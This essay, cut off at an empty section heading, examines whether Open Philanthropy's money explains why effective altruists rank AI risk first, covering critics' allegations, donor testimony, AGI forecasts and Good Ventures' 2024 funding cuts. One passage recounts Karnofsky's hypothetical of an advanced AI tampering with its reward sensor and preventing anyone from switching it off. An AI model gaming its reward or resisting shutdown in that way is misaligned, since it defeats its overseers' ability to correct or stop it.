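# AI's Rank Among Effective Altruist Priorities as AI Safety Funding Diversified, 2023–2026

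## Open Philanthropy, cause rankings and the question about them

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and working time, and then act on their conclusions. Its early members cared chiefly about global poverty. During the 2010s, a growing number of them, and several of the organisations they had founded, concluded that the world's most pressing problem was the risk of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In the same years, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) became the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, meaning research, policy work and training that aim to reduce severe harm from advanced AI. People have long disputed whether Open Philanthropy's money explains why AI ranks so high among EA priorities. That dispute changed between 2023 and 2026, when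 other foundations, governments and people who had become rich through AI companies also began to fund AI safety.

*Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, an article in Transformer, an AI publication whose primary funder is Coefficient Giving, describes effective altruism as a philanthropic movement that urges people to maximise the good done per dollar. The article also describes it as a social and ideological movement that prizes empiricism, impartiality and sometimes technocracy. The social side matters to the dispute because people who share employers, conferences and funders can come to share priorities for reasons that have little to do with argument.

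### How effective altruists rank causes

Most donors look for a good charity within a cause they already care about. Effective altruists try to choose the cause first, because they think causes differ enormously in how much good an extra dollar or worker can do. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, estimates that additional work on the most pressing problems can be 100 to 1,000 times as valuable in expectation as additional work on familiar causes such as education in rich countries.

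The usual method scores each problem on three criteria. Coefficient Giving (2025), announcing its new name, defines importance (others call it scale) as how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little philanthropic money the problem already attracts; the less it attracts, the further the next dollar should go. Tractability is the extent to which philanthropic money can contribute to further progress. Coefficient Giving's example is lead poisoning, which causes around a million deaths a year, a toll similar to that of malaria or tuberculosis. Before 2024 it drew only $10–15 million a year from philanthropists, less than 1% of what either of those diseases received. The problem also looked tractable. After a 2019 study found high levels of lead in turmeric in Bangladesh, the country's food safety authority took action, and a follow-up study found that blood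 lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%.

In 2016, 80,000 Hours used the three criteria to give each problem a numerical score, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. Every two points stood for a factor of ten. AI risk scored highest of the ten areas, and health in the developing world scored lowest. 80,000 Hours concluded that AI risk was more than a thousand times as promising as health in the developing world, a gap of over six points.

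That figure depended mostly on baseline assumptions, which readers could vary by taking a quiz. 80,000 Hours names four assumptions that drive its present list: that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work) may come soon and change a great deal; that the largest catastrophes deserve special weight; that future generations matter; and that efforts with very uncertain effects are worth backing. It says that without these assumptions AI would stand out less, and factory farming and global health would move up. Someone who also gave no moral weight to animals might put global health first. But a reader who rejects only the concern for future generations and animals, and still expects transformative AI by 2030, would plausibly keep AI at or near the top because of the danger to people alive today.

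80,000 Hours ranks problems by the value of an additional person or dollar, so a problem should fall in the ranking as it attracts money and people and becomes less neglected, unless it also comes to look larger or more solvable. The organization acknowledges that it would have to lower its top problems if working on them became common sense. New funders for AI safety are therefore, by themselves, a reason for AI to rank lower, which makes a stable ranking hard to interpret.

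### Why AI risk entered the list

The basic argument predates Open Philanthropy's interest. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Existential risks from artificial intelligence* outlines it, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) covers it in detail. A machine much more intelligent than people might use its intelligence to gain a decisive strategic lead over them. If its behaviour were then incompatible with human well-being, it could threaten humanity's survival, even without consciousness or ill will.

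Effective altruists already had their three criteria when they encountered this argument. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, recounts how looking for big, solvable and neglected problems led the organisation from global health to preventing pandemics and then, years before ChatGPT, to AI risk.

Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky made the case there. His May 2016 essay *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A companion essay that month, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, put the chance of such AI within twenty years at 10% or more and went through the criteria one at a time.

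On importance, Karnofsky worried mainly about misuse, in which authoritarians or terrorists might gain an enormously powerful tool, and about accidents. To illustrate an accident, he began with a program that learns to play a video game by maximising its score. A far more capable system operating outside a game might do best by tampering with the sensor that reports its reward and stopping anyone from switching it off. He did not think a global catastrophe of this kind was very likely. But Open Philanthropy reasoned in expected value, which weights the size of an outcome by its probability, and he thought the stakes were large enough that even a modest probability made the cause an outlier.

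He found neglectedness easy to show. Few organisations worked on the risks, most of them already had ties to effective altruism, and the one comparably large private donor he knew of, Elon Musk, had turned to a new nonprofit called OpenAI. Tractability had been his biggest reservation, since work on a technology that might be a century away could easily be wasted. His view shifted because the technology might be much nearer and because conversations persuaded him that there were technical problems worth working on immediately. He called much of the reasoning "highly debatable", and the commitment he announced for 2016 was more of senior staff time than of money.

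80,000 Hours, which publishes the best-known cause ranking, dates its top ranking for AI to 2016, the same year as Open Philanthropy's commitment. The timing alone doesn't show which led to which.

### Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving

Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana, and Cari Tuna, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter. In *Our Story*, they recall that they set it up in 2011 to give away the vast majority of their wealth and were open to any cause. Most advisers told them to follow their passions. The turning point was a conversation with Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, about iodine deficiency, which is a leading cause of intellectual disability and is easily prevented with iodised salt. They wondered how many similar problems there were.

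Open Philanthropy grew out of that conversation. It began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, took its name in 2014 and, according to GiveWell (2017), became an independent organisation in June 2017. Good Ventures has the money but, as Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* notes, no staff of its own. Open Philanthropy's staff compared causes, found grants and recommended them.

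Good Ventures does not follow every recommendation. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published a month before the organization changed its name from Open Philanthropy, mentions strong opportunities that Good Ventures chose not to fund. It cites some conservative groups that work on AI policy as an example of a possible poor fit. For AI safety, then, "Open Philanthropy's money" has mostly meant one couple's fortune, spent on the staff's advice and within limits the couple set.

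Coefficient Giving dates its AI safety funding to 2015, when it helped fund a call for research proposals by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Musk supplied most of the money for that programme. Coefficient Giving has always funded other causes too. By November 2025, it had helped Moskovitz and Tuna give more than $4 billion to causes including malaria vaccines, farm animal welfare and housing reform.

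Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) explains that for most of the organisation's history its staff had worked mainly as outsourced staff for Good Ventures, and many outsiders treated the two as the same, "a fair assumption given where we started". By 2025, other donors had become a core part of the work. Outsiders also kept confusing Open Philanthropy with better-known bodies, and "open" no longer suited an organisation that had stopped publishing notes of nearly every conversation with an expert. When it changed its name, the organisation also turned its internal programmes into funds that any large donor can join. It kept its mission, its three criteria and its partnership with Good Ventures.

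The new structure does not appear to mean that the organisation's AI money now comes from many donors. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported at the time that outside donors had given more than $300 million over two years on Open Philanthropy's recommendations, mostly to global health. In AI safety, the staff had typically advised other donors on separate gifts, without pooling the money.

### Four meanings of "AI ranks first"

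People who argue over whether effective altruists put AI first often rely on different facts. One source is surveys of members, but the results depend on how the question is worded. In the *EA Survey 2019*, run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, global poverty was the most popular single cause, while the most popular broad area was the long-term future, which includes AI and other catastrophic risks.

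Another kind of ranking is the list of priorities that an organisation publishes, as 80,000 Hours does. Such a list reflects the judgement of a small staff, but it can influence many readers. It also draws on advice from others, and 80,000 Hours names Coefficient Giving as one source.

AI's rank can also be judged by where donors' money goes and where people take jobs. Jobs are the hardest of these measures to observe, and the usual substitute is a count of vacancies. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) reports that AI postings on its job board rose through 2023, levelled off in 2024 and reached a new high in January 2025, although AI had topped the organization's list of problems since 2016. 80,000 Hours also warns on the board that the number of roles in an area does not indicate the area's importance. Its *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board*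 (2026) announced that the board would stop listing mid-career and senior posts in global health, animal welfare and climate change, because AI progress that year had raised the expected impact of work on AI relative to work in those areas. Any rise in AI's share of the listings after the change in July 2026 will therefore partly reflect the organization's published ranking.

Published priorities and funding can rank causes very differently. 80,000 Hours, which decided in 2025 to concentrate on AGI, puts AI first and global health well down its list. Yet *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) estimated that of about $2 billion that effective-giving organisations directed in 2025, roughly 50% went to global health and 30% to all global catastrophic risks, including AI. Lucas Moore works for Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a tenth of their income to effective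 charities, and he made this rough split with an AI model's help. It omits some funders active in AI safety that did not share their figures. They would have to add some $400 million for catastrophic risks to match global health.

Moore's figures also show that Coefficient Giving sent about half of its money to catastrophic risks, compared with about a tenth for all the other organisations combined.

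### The allegation, and why new funders look like a test

Critics allege that effective altruists came to rank AI risk first because one funder, Open Philanthropy, paid for most of the work on it. They argue that people whose salaries and projects depended on that funder had good reason to adopt its priorities and little reason to dispute them in public.

A wider funding base looks like a test of the charge that one funder's money keeps AI in first place. If the charge is right, AI should slip as researchers and organisations find other funders and become freer to disagree. If AI ranks first because of the arguments for it, a change of funders should make little difference. Open Philanthropy conceded part of the critics' premise in October 2025, when it described itself and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy and asked new donors to correct its blind spots. One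 blind spot it named was that it had been slow to see that advances in AI were raising the returns to technical safety research. It was glad that a separate fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had paid for some of that work in the meantime. This is good evidence that a dominant funder shapes which AI safety work gets done, but much weaker evidence about why effective altruists chose AI over malaria.

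The test is only as good as the facts behind it, and four points are in dispute:

1. Whether Open Philanthropy's share of AI safety funding really fell. Other donors can give far more than before while the largest one grows faster still.
2. Whether the new funders are independent of it, in their money, their staff and their reasons for choosing AI.
3. Whether AI kept its rank, and in which of the four senses.
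4. What a lasting ranking can show about its original cause. Money might have put AI first and something else, such as the progress of AI itself, might keep it there.

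## The view that Open Philanthropy's money put AI first

### What the critics wrote

The fullest case against Open Philanthropy's influence came from people who lived on grants or were applying for them. In January 2023, about ten effective altruists published *Doing EA Better*, a post of more than 20,000 words, on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. They stayed anonymous because they feared for their careers and future funding. Most worked on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects), and several worked on AI. They wrote most of the post before November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and the movement lost one of its largest donors, FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried.

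They wrote that Open Philanthropy was by far the most powerful funder in the movement, so its choice of causes had "an extremely large influence on the direction of the movement". Almost every EA organisation, including 80,000 Hours, had started or grown with its money, and many smaller grantmakers also drew on it. Its spending on catastrophic risks went mostly to AI and engineered pandemics. Both Open Philanthropy and the wider movement seemed to treat AI as the main issue by a wide margin.

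The authors also asked whose interests this suited. A few technology fortunes funded most of the movement's work, and AI was "the threat most interesting to people who made their fortunes in computing". Climate change, which threatens poor people most and raises awkward questions about economic growth, received little attention. The authors described an "orthodoxy" of beliefs that Open Philanthropy and other core institutions shared and promoted. It included longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and the usual three criteria for choosing causes. They argued that when effective altruists called someone "value-aligned", they usually meant that the person accepted these beliefs.

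But the authors did not claim that AI would have ranked lower without the money. They applauded nearly every cause that Open Philanthropy funded, and they accepted that the match between donors' interests and the movement's priorities might be a coincidence. They said they were questioning AI's "huge emphasis" without dismissing the risk. They also suspected effective altruists themselves of bias, because a movement full of analytic philosophers and computer scientists had concluded that the best way to save the world was to pay people in those fields. A change of donor won't remove that bias if it is the reason AI ranks so high.

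Other critics use stronger language about power. In *Democratising Risk*, a critique of how researchers study existential risk, Cremer and Kemp (2021) counted $196 million in Open Philanthropy grants for risks from AI up to 1 December 2021, against $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. The paper's 2024 edition describes the field's dominant approach as serving the interests of elites who are adding to the danger. In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), a forum post about the paper's reception, Carla Zoe Cremer objected to letting a few wealthy donors and their advisers "dictate the evolution of an entire field".

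A more detached account, Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, also supports this view. It puts Open Philanthropy's grants to the field at $330 million by 2023. Campos and Schiff think the effect of that money is hard to overstate. It funded training for young researchers, fellowships, conferences, and both older and new institutes, which let Open Philanthropy "express its strategic preferences and ideology" through many channels.

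These claims are all about who steered a movement or a field. The allegation about AI's rank depends on a more specific claim, that effective altruists would not have put AI first if Moskovitz and Tuna had spent their fortune only on causes such as malaria and farm animals. The critics offer several parts of an argument for that claim.

### How a funder could change a ranking

The simplest way Open Philanthropy's money could have put AI first is through jobs. AI safety grants largely pay salaries, often to effective altruists, who then give talks, answer surveys and advise students, whereas grants for malaria nets buy nets for people outside the movement. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, a hostile article by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, borrows a version of this contrast from Mollie Gleiberman, who wrote a dissertation on the movement. The contrast helps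 critics explain how the money could have favored AI even though Open Philanthropy also spent heavily on global health, since its AI grants probably added far more voices to the movement per dollar.

If grant-funded jobs led people to put AI first, the number who did so should have risen after the grants, with some delay for hiring. Stronger evidence would be individuals moving AI up their own lists after taking those jobs. The critics offer evidence of how large the grants were and what they paid for, but they do not track anyone's ranking before and after a job. Their evidence therefore cannot rule out that the people who applied already feared AI.

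Grants can also confer status, which can influence people who receive none of the money. If grants work this way, a cause's reputation should rise sharply when a respected funder adopts it, and an organisation that narrowly won a grant should gain more esteem than a similar one that narrowly missed. Nobody seems to have made that comparison. *Doing EA Better* provides more circumstantial evidence, reporting that senior grantmakers and funders, along with the movement's best-known authors, filled a disproportionate share of the keynotes and staged interviews at EA events. Grantmakers therefore had status, but it is less clear whether they passed it on to AI, because global health and animal welfare had the same funder's endorsement.

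Fear is the mechanism that critics have documented best. Cremer recounts that her paper with Luke Kemp went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, and that they lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. Some people, often senior scholars, tried to stop its publication and told her privately that criticising central figures could cost them funding from EA sources such as Open Philanthropy. *Doing EA Better* concluded more generally that the only safe strategy for most people was to "keep your mouth shut". A couple of the people who wrote it had already left the movement or felt pushed out. It also accused EA organisations of hiring inexperienced but like-minded people over outside experts, and cited a young specialist in disaster risk whom effective altruists had repeatedly told to switch to AI alignment.

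Cremer said she did not know how far the fear was justified. Several people with a say over grants replied beneath her post. One promised that such criticism would not count against anyone in his decisions, and another wrote that whoever had warned her "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". In a comment on *Doing EA Better*, the researcher John Halstead said that people had rewarded him for arguing that most of the money EA had spent was highly suboptimal. He asked what serious cases of retaliation there were besides the disputed one of Cremer and Kemp. Funders' assurances can't settle whether the fear was justified, because applicants see which projects receive grants but rarely learn why others were rejected.

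Fear of losing a grant, even if well founded, explains why researchers stay silent better than it explains what they believe. A researcher who worries about a grant may avoid saying publicly that AI is overrated, but can still say so in an anonymous survey. If fear were keeping AI's ranking high, AI should rank noticeably lower in anonymous surveys than in signed posts and official lists. There was such a gap in 2019, when global poverty was still the most popular single cause in Rethink Priorities' survey, three years after 80,000 Hours had put AI first. Fear could explain that gap, but so could full-time staff having spent longer with the arguments than the average member. If hiring and departures were responsible for AI's rise, the movement's average opinion would shift towards AI while few individuals changed their minds.

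The last way Open Philanthropy's money could have put AI first is through the organisations that teach newcomers. 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports local groups and runs conferences, both took money from Open Philanthropy. If depending on that money shaped what they taught, their materials should have focused more on AI after the grants began, and people who came through their programmes should rank AI higher than similar people who found the movement in other ways.

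There is decent evidence that such organisations led people towards AI. Techdirt cites a 2018 document in which the Centre for Effective Altruism described its outreach as a funnel and valued getting a few people all the way through more than moving everyone along one stage. According to the movement's own 2017 survey, newcomers typically started with poverty and found AI more appealing after further exposure. Sam Hilton, a community organiser, wrote in 2020 that his careers adviser at 80,000 Hours seemed to have a hidden agenda to push him into AI.

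The dates fit poorly with an explanation based on money, though. In 2011, four years before Open Philanthropy first funded AI safety, an influential member of Giving What We Can was already recommending that the group that became 80,000 Hours talk publicly about "lives saved" and let its committed members hear about existential risk. Open Philanthropy's money may have drawn more people in, but others had already decided to guide them towards existential risk.

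### Deference to power or to judgement

Critics also say that effective altruists defer too readily to their main funder. People can act on a donor's opinion without believing it, but those who spend years on a project partly because someone pays for it may well persuade themselves that it is important.

A more charitable reading is that people deferred to Open Philanthropy because they respected its judgement, and would have done so without any grants. It employed capable researchers who spent years comparing causes, and someone with less time could reasonably give their conclusions some weight. If the funder's power explains the deference, grantees should follow it more closely than people it does not pay, and should move away from its views once they have other income. If respect explains it, people without grants should defer about as much, and people should also defer to admired thinkers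 who have no grants to give.

Some of the critics' own evidence suggests that effective altruists put AI first out of respect for other people's judgment rather than because of money. *Doing EA Better* complains of deference to Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, who were known mainly for their ideas. Techdirt quotes Austin Chen, co-founder of the forecasting site Manifold Markets, who wrote in 2020 that basically all the smart effective altruists he trusted seemed to favour longtermism. He said he felt a vague obligation to join in, although evidence-based charity had attracted him to effective altruism.

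Open Philanthropy's financial influence is hard to separate from the respect its research earned, because the same fortune paid both the grantees and the researchers. Funding can also make sincere respect misleading. If ten organisations adopt a priority because their funder favours it, an onlooker may mistake the funder's single judgement for eleven independent ones.

### From "could" to "did"

All of these mechanisms are plausible, but they show only that Open Philanthropy could have shaped what people believed, and some of the movement's harshest critics provide evidence that its leaders' views came first. *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (Gleiberman 2023) draws on four years of online observation and an analysis of 4,836 documents. It concludes that AI and existential risk had preoccupied the movement's leaders and most engaged members from the beginning,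 while global poverty served as its public face. In 2012, for instance, MacAskill wrote approvingly that newcomers tended to start with poverty or animal suffering and were often convinced by the arguments for reducing existential risk. Techdirt, which relies heavily on Gleiberman's work, likewise denies that 2016 marked a change of mission. If they are right, the movement's leaders already held much of their ranking of causes before Open Philanthropy made its first AI grant.

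Beliefs also spread from the movement to the funder. *Doing EA Better* cites Luke Muehlhauser as an example of a revolving door. In 2015 he left the directorship of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, to join Open Philanthropy. Within two years Open Philanthropy had given MIRI a $500,000 grant, and its total funding for MIRI later passed $14 million. The case raises fair concerns about conflicts of interest, but it doesn't support the view that the funder's money put AI first, because Muehlhauser already worked on AI risk before he joined and the grants came afterwards.

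Karnofsky says that arguments and conversations changed his mind. He has written on Open Philanthropy's website that getting to know effective altruists reduced his scepticism of the kinds of ideas they pursued. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way*, which traces the turn towards AI largely to longtermist reasoning, quotes his 2016 admission that close relationships among people focused on one cause bring a "greatly elevated risk that we aren't being objective".

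Halstead makes a similar point about the donors. He wrote that the movement had persuaded two billionaires, that a third had believed in it before he became rich, and that the vast majority of billionaires ignored it. He also could not see how slowing AI down would benefit technology founders as a group. So the donors may have given money because they already believed the ideas. But money could still help explain which idea won, even if nobody changed their opinion in exchange for it. Many ideas compete for attention in a young movement, and those that happen to appeal to rich technologists will spread if they receive hundreds of millions of dollars.

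The early quotations also come from founders and keen forum users in a small movement, so they are weak evidence of what the thousands who joined later would have thought without well-funded careers, courses and conferences in AI safety. Campos and Schiff's history is consistent with funding having had a large effect, since the field relied on a small circle of private donors until 2015 and then grew quickly in many directions. They also describe power within AI safety shifting from MIRI, which thought the problem was extremely hard, to a more optimistic school that worked closely with AI companies. Karnofsky was a leading figure in that school, so Open Philanthropy's grants plausibly helped it. But the two sides disagreed about how to make AI safe, and both had already chosen to prioritise AI over malaria.

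The claim that Open Philanthropy's money originated the ranking therefore looks weak. A much more credible claim, though still unproven, is that the money helped spread the ranking from a committed core to the movement's institutions and many more of its members. Better evidence would be rankings from the same people before and after they took funding, or a comparison of local groups that depended on Open Philanthropy to different degrees.

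### The strong and weak versions

This view has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, AI stays first only because Open Philanthropy keeps funding work on it. In the weak version, Open Philanthropy's money raised AI to first place, and careers, friendships, reading lists and reputations now keep it there without further funding. The weak version describes lock-in, where a pattern persists after its original cause has weakened.

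*Doing EA Better* contains some of each. It proposed splitting the big funders into smaller independent bodies within three years, and halving every institution's reliance on EA funders and technology billionaires within five. Those remedies make most sense if present dependence is causing the harm. But it also raised concerns about a "founder effect", in which a few early thinkers' assumptions persist, and about feedback loops that would lock the movement into an increasingly rigid course. New funders might do little about either problem.

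The strong version's predictions for 2023–2026 depend on which feature of the money matters. Jobs depend on the total amount, so if Open Philanthropy's share of AI safety funding falls while its grants keep growing, it is still creating advocates, and AI should hold its rank or rise. Critics' fear of losing funding depends on whether they can find another funder who won't consult Open Philanthropy. A falling share should therefore produce more open dissent before any drop in AI's rank. If the share did not fall, or if the new funders rely on Open Philanthropy's advice, the strong version has not been tested.

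| What to look at, 2023–2026 | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations that replace most of their Open Philanthropy income with independent money | Some move AI down, and their staff disagree more openly | They keep AI first |
| Signed criticism of AI's rank | Grows among people who have other income | Changes little, because colleagues and reputation still discourage it |
| Newcomers who join through independently funded programmes | Rank AI lower than those from Open Philanthropy's grantees | Rank AI about the same, because the teachers and reading lists are the same |
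| Long-standing members | Shift as their funding shifts | Hold on to AI, so that change comes mainly as people leave and join |

In a broader form of the strong version, money for AI safety from any source keeps AI first in the ranking. This version predicts that AI will stay first as new donors arrive, so a stable ranking could not be evidence against it. It is also a different accusation, because it does not single out Open Philanthropy.

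The weak version is also hard to test because it predicts that AI keeps its rank, and so does the view that the arguments for AI were good all along. The two views predict different outcomes only when the reasons for prioritizing AI change. People persuaded by arguments should rank AI lower if the danger comes to look smaller or if new money makes the cause less neglected, whereas a ranking sustained by careers and habit would barely move. But one large change in these years gave old members a fresh reason to keep AI first. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, as Campos and Schiff recount, AI risk drew a surge of public attention and interested talent. The surge also brought in new people whose interest owed little to any grant.

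Defenders of the strong version can also fairly argue that it is too early to judge, because grants run for years and people don't drop a specialism as soon as their salary comes from somewhere else. The five-year deadline in *Doing EA Better* doesn't fall until January 2028. An unchanged ranking in 2026 would count most against the strong version in organisations that switched funders around 2023 and have since replaced much of their staff.

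## The view that arguments came first and money only steered the work

People who reject the critics' account often make two claims together. The first is that arguments, and later the visible progress of AI, persuaded both Open Philanthropy and the rest of the movement. The second is that Open Philanthropy's money determined which AI work got done, but not whether AI became the top priority. The claims need different evidence, and a person can hold either without the other. For example, someone might think that effective altruists put AI first mostly because of friendship and fashion, and that the money only determined which AI projects survived.

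### Donors who came to AI reluctantly

*Doing EA Better* remarked on how well the movement's priorities suited people who got rich from computing. Karnofsky replied in a comment beneath the post that he, Tuna and Moskovitz had all been reluctant to work on existential risks. As he remembered it, they concluded that they should despite that reluctance, and had no pet cause to promote. He understood why people distrust technology donors who fund work on technology. But he did not think Open Philanthropy should spread its money more widely among existential risks, given his view of how large and how neglected each one was.

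If Karnofsky is right, people who already worried about AI persuaded the donors, and the grants followed. He had an obvious interest in telling the story this way, because he was defending an organisation he had co-founded against the charge that it served its donors' tastes. Outsiders also can't check what three people felt years earlier.

The order of events supports him somewhat. Moskovitz and Tuna were first excited about iodised salt, and donors with a passion for AI would hardly have set up a foundation and then waited four years to fund AI safety. In their letter, Moskovitz and Tuna stress that they began this work years before ChatGPT drew attention to it. They have as much interest as Karnofsky in looking open-minded, but the dates of the grants do not depend on anyone's memory.

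One commenter replied, in effect, that donors who had changed their minds to fit the culture of Silicon Valley were still products of that culture. Karnofsky's testimony can't rule that out, since even a reluctant convert can absorb the views of the people around him. It also covers only three people, whereas the critics' more credible claim concerns the thousands who joined the movement after the grants had begun. Although his reply is decent evidence against the idea that two billionaires imposed a personal interest on a charitable movement, it is poor evidence about how the ranking spread.

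### How progress in AI could raise the ranking and the money together

AI's rank and the money for AI safety could also have risen together without either causing the other. ChatGPT let anyone with a web browser try a system far more capable than most people had expected to see so soon. An effective altruist who scored AI risk on the usual criteria of importance, tractability and neglectedness had reason to raise the first two scores. The problem looked more important because dangerous systems seemed nearer, and more tractable because researchers now had capable systems to study. The neglectedness score would fall only later, as money arrived. This reasoning did not depend on grants, and donors who saw the same news had the same reason to give more.

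Karnofsky tied AI's priority to how soon transformative AI might arrive. In 2016, he wrote that AI would probably have remained a focus area for Open Philanthropy even if he had put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years below 10%. But he said his higher estimate was an important reason for giving the cause as much priority as he planned. By that logic, evidence that transformative AI was coming sooner should have raised the cause's rank.

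Karnofsky's estimates of when transformative AI would arrive moved much earlier. In a December 2025 reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* on the forum LessWrong, he recalled that in late 2021 he had put the chance of transformative AI at 10% or more by 2036 and at about 50% by 2060. He now thought it more likely than not by around 2031.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement could have influenced people who don't follow the technology closely. Effective altruists who had ranked AI lower because experts seemed to dismiss the danger lost much of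 their reason for doing so. Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for AI Safety, so its money played some part in the statement, but Hinton's signature carried weight because of his reputation, which did not depend on those grants.

Some evidence suggests that interest grew faster than money. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, Todd writes that the AI safety community had grown rapidly since the "ChatGPT wake-up call", while available funding did not seem to have kept pace. If grants were the main draw, the money should have grown first. But this is one insider's impression, and Todd was urging readers to donate.

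Open Philanthropy's own explanation for its growth in this period is harder to interpret. Introducing *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* on the EA Forum, chief executive Alexander Berger wrote that a chaotic couple of years had led the organisation to revise its priorities and expand its work on global catastrophic risks. ChatGPT appeared in those years, but FTX also collapsed, and the loss of a large donor is a reason to spend more regardless of AI's progress.

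ChatGPT came too late to explain why 80,000 Hours put AI first in 2016. Earlier progress might help explain it, because people close to the research noticed advances that the public mostly ignored. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, started the December 2025 discussion and posted the same question on the EA Forum (Yudkowsky, 2025). There, MacAskill described a scare in 2017, when a couple of leading safety researchers had begun arguing that artificial general intelligence might be five years away. AlphaGo and AlphaZero, programs that had mastered the board game Go, had also unsettled people.

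Toby Ord added a record from the same year. He had asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, to draw curves showing how likely they thought AGI was by each future date. Nobody saw anyone else's curve during the exercise. The eight people's median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three times), 2035, 2054 and 2079, which gives a median of 2034.

The institute took some of Open Philanthropy's money, so its staff were not fully independent. But at least half of them expected AGI within about seventeen years, while Karnofsky's published case had relied on at least a 10% chance of it within twenty. If the staff had merely been repeating their funder's opinion, their forecasts would not have been so much bolder. The forecasts support the view that some of the concern about AI arose independently of the money better than Karnofsky's recollections do, although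 the staff made them a year after AI had reached the top of the 80,000 Hours list.

### What Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024

The clearest evidence that money steers the work is a 2024 decision by Good Ventures that had little to do with any new argument about AI. In *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), the foundation announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It would also stop entering new causes by default for the time being, though it expected to keep increasing its grants in most of its existing areas. The foundation said that rapid expansion had overstretched its leaders, because each new cause took up their time and energy. It acknowledged that it was very likely giving up significant opportunities to do good, and said that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision.

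When Berger shared the announcement on the EA Forum on 14 June 2024, he apologised to the affected grantees. He cited the question of whether digital minds could be moral patients (beings whose welfare matters for its own sake) as one example of an area his staff had wanted to explore but Good Ventures would not fund. He also called the field's reliance on one funder a structural risk, especially in work on catastrophic risks.

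Neither organisation published a full list of the affected areas, so grantees and forum users pieced one together. On the animal side they named work on wild animals and on invertebrates such as farmed shrimp. Todd later sorted the affected AI work into four categories of his own:

- many think tanks with Republican leanings (he names the Foundation for American Innovation)
- what he calls "post-alignment" questions, including whether AI systems could be sentient and how to regulate an explosion in economic growth
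- the rationality community, a movement concerned with clear reasoning that overlaps with effective altruism, including LessWrong, its parent organisation Lightcone Infrastructure, and MIRI
- outreach to high-school students

When one forum user complained that Good Ventures was cutting animal work to pay for AI, another replied that the farm animal welfare budget would stay the same and that some of the cuts were to AI work. Money withdrawn from shrimp welfare would go to other farm animals. So the decision mostly moved money within causes.

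Moskovitz spent hours answering questions beneath Berger's post. He wrote that every area he funded caused him stress and used up energy, attention and political influence, which he had less of to spare than money. He had therefore cut areas where his conviction was low and the potential for trouble was high, such as insect welfare. He had thought about insect welfare for a long time without becoming convinced that it deserved money ahead of chickens, cows or pigs, and he preferred to let someone who believed in it take over. He wanted other donors to help defend unusual work, and he objected when people reduced his reasons to a fear of bad publicity.

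He also thought AI safety deserved more of his limited attention at the time, which was one of his reasons for cutting back elsewhere, including on some work related to AI.

Moskovitz said he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to leave these choices to its staff. He had once suggested giving money to an independent body that would choose the grants itself, but the staff persuaded him that critics would still hold him responsible. He had experienced this kind of blame when people in San Francisco accused him of supporting a controversial district attorney because of a 2019 grant to a group that later backed the man. The grant had been for unrelated work.

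Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, gives a less kind account of the change in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a podcast episode with Timothy Telleen-Lawton and a co-host. He claims that Moskovitz began to worry more about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions, he says, so a project had to be obviously safe for the donor's reputation, not just safe. The hosts warn that the conversation is one-sided, and Habryka had a grievance because Lightcone had lost support. But Moskovitz accepted part of the description, telling Habryka that he could not get to know every grantee and had needed to make broad cuts.

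In October 2025, Good Ventures reversed some of its policy. Open Philanthropy said the foundation was again open to supporting work on digital minds and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work case by case. Both the withdrawal and the return depended heavily on what one couple felt able to support, which gives them a great deal of power over which AI questions people are paid to work on. Nothing in the episode suggests that they used that power to move anyone from malaria work to AI work.

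### The gaps that other donors could fill

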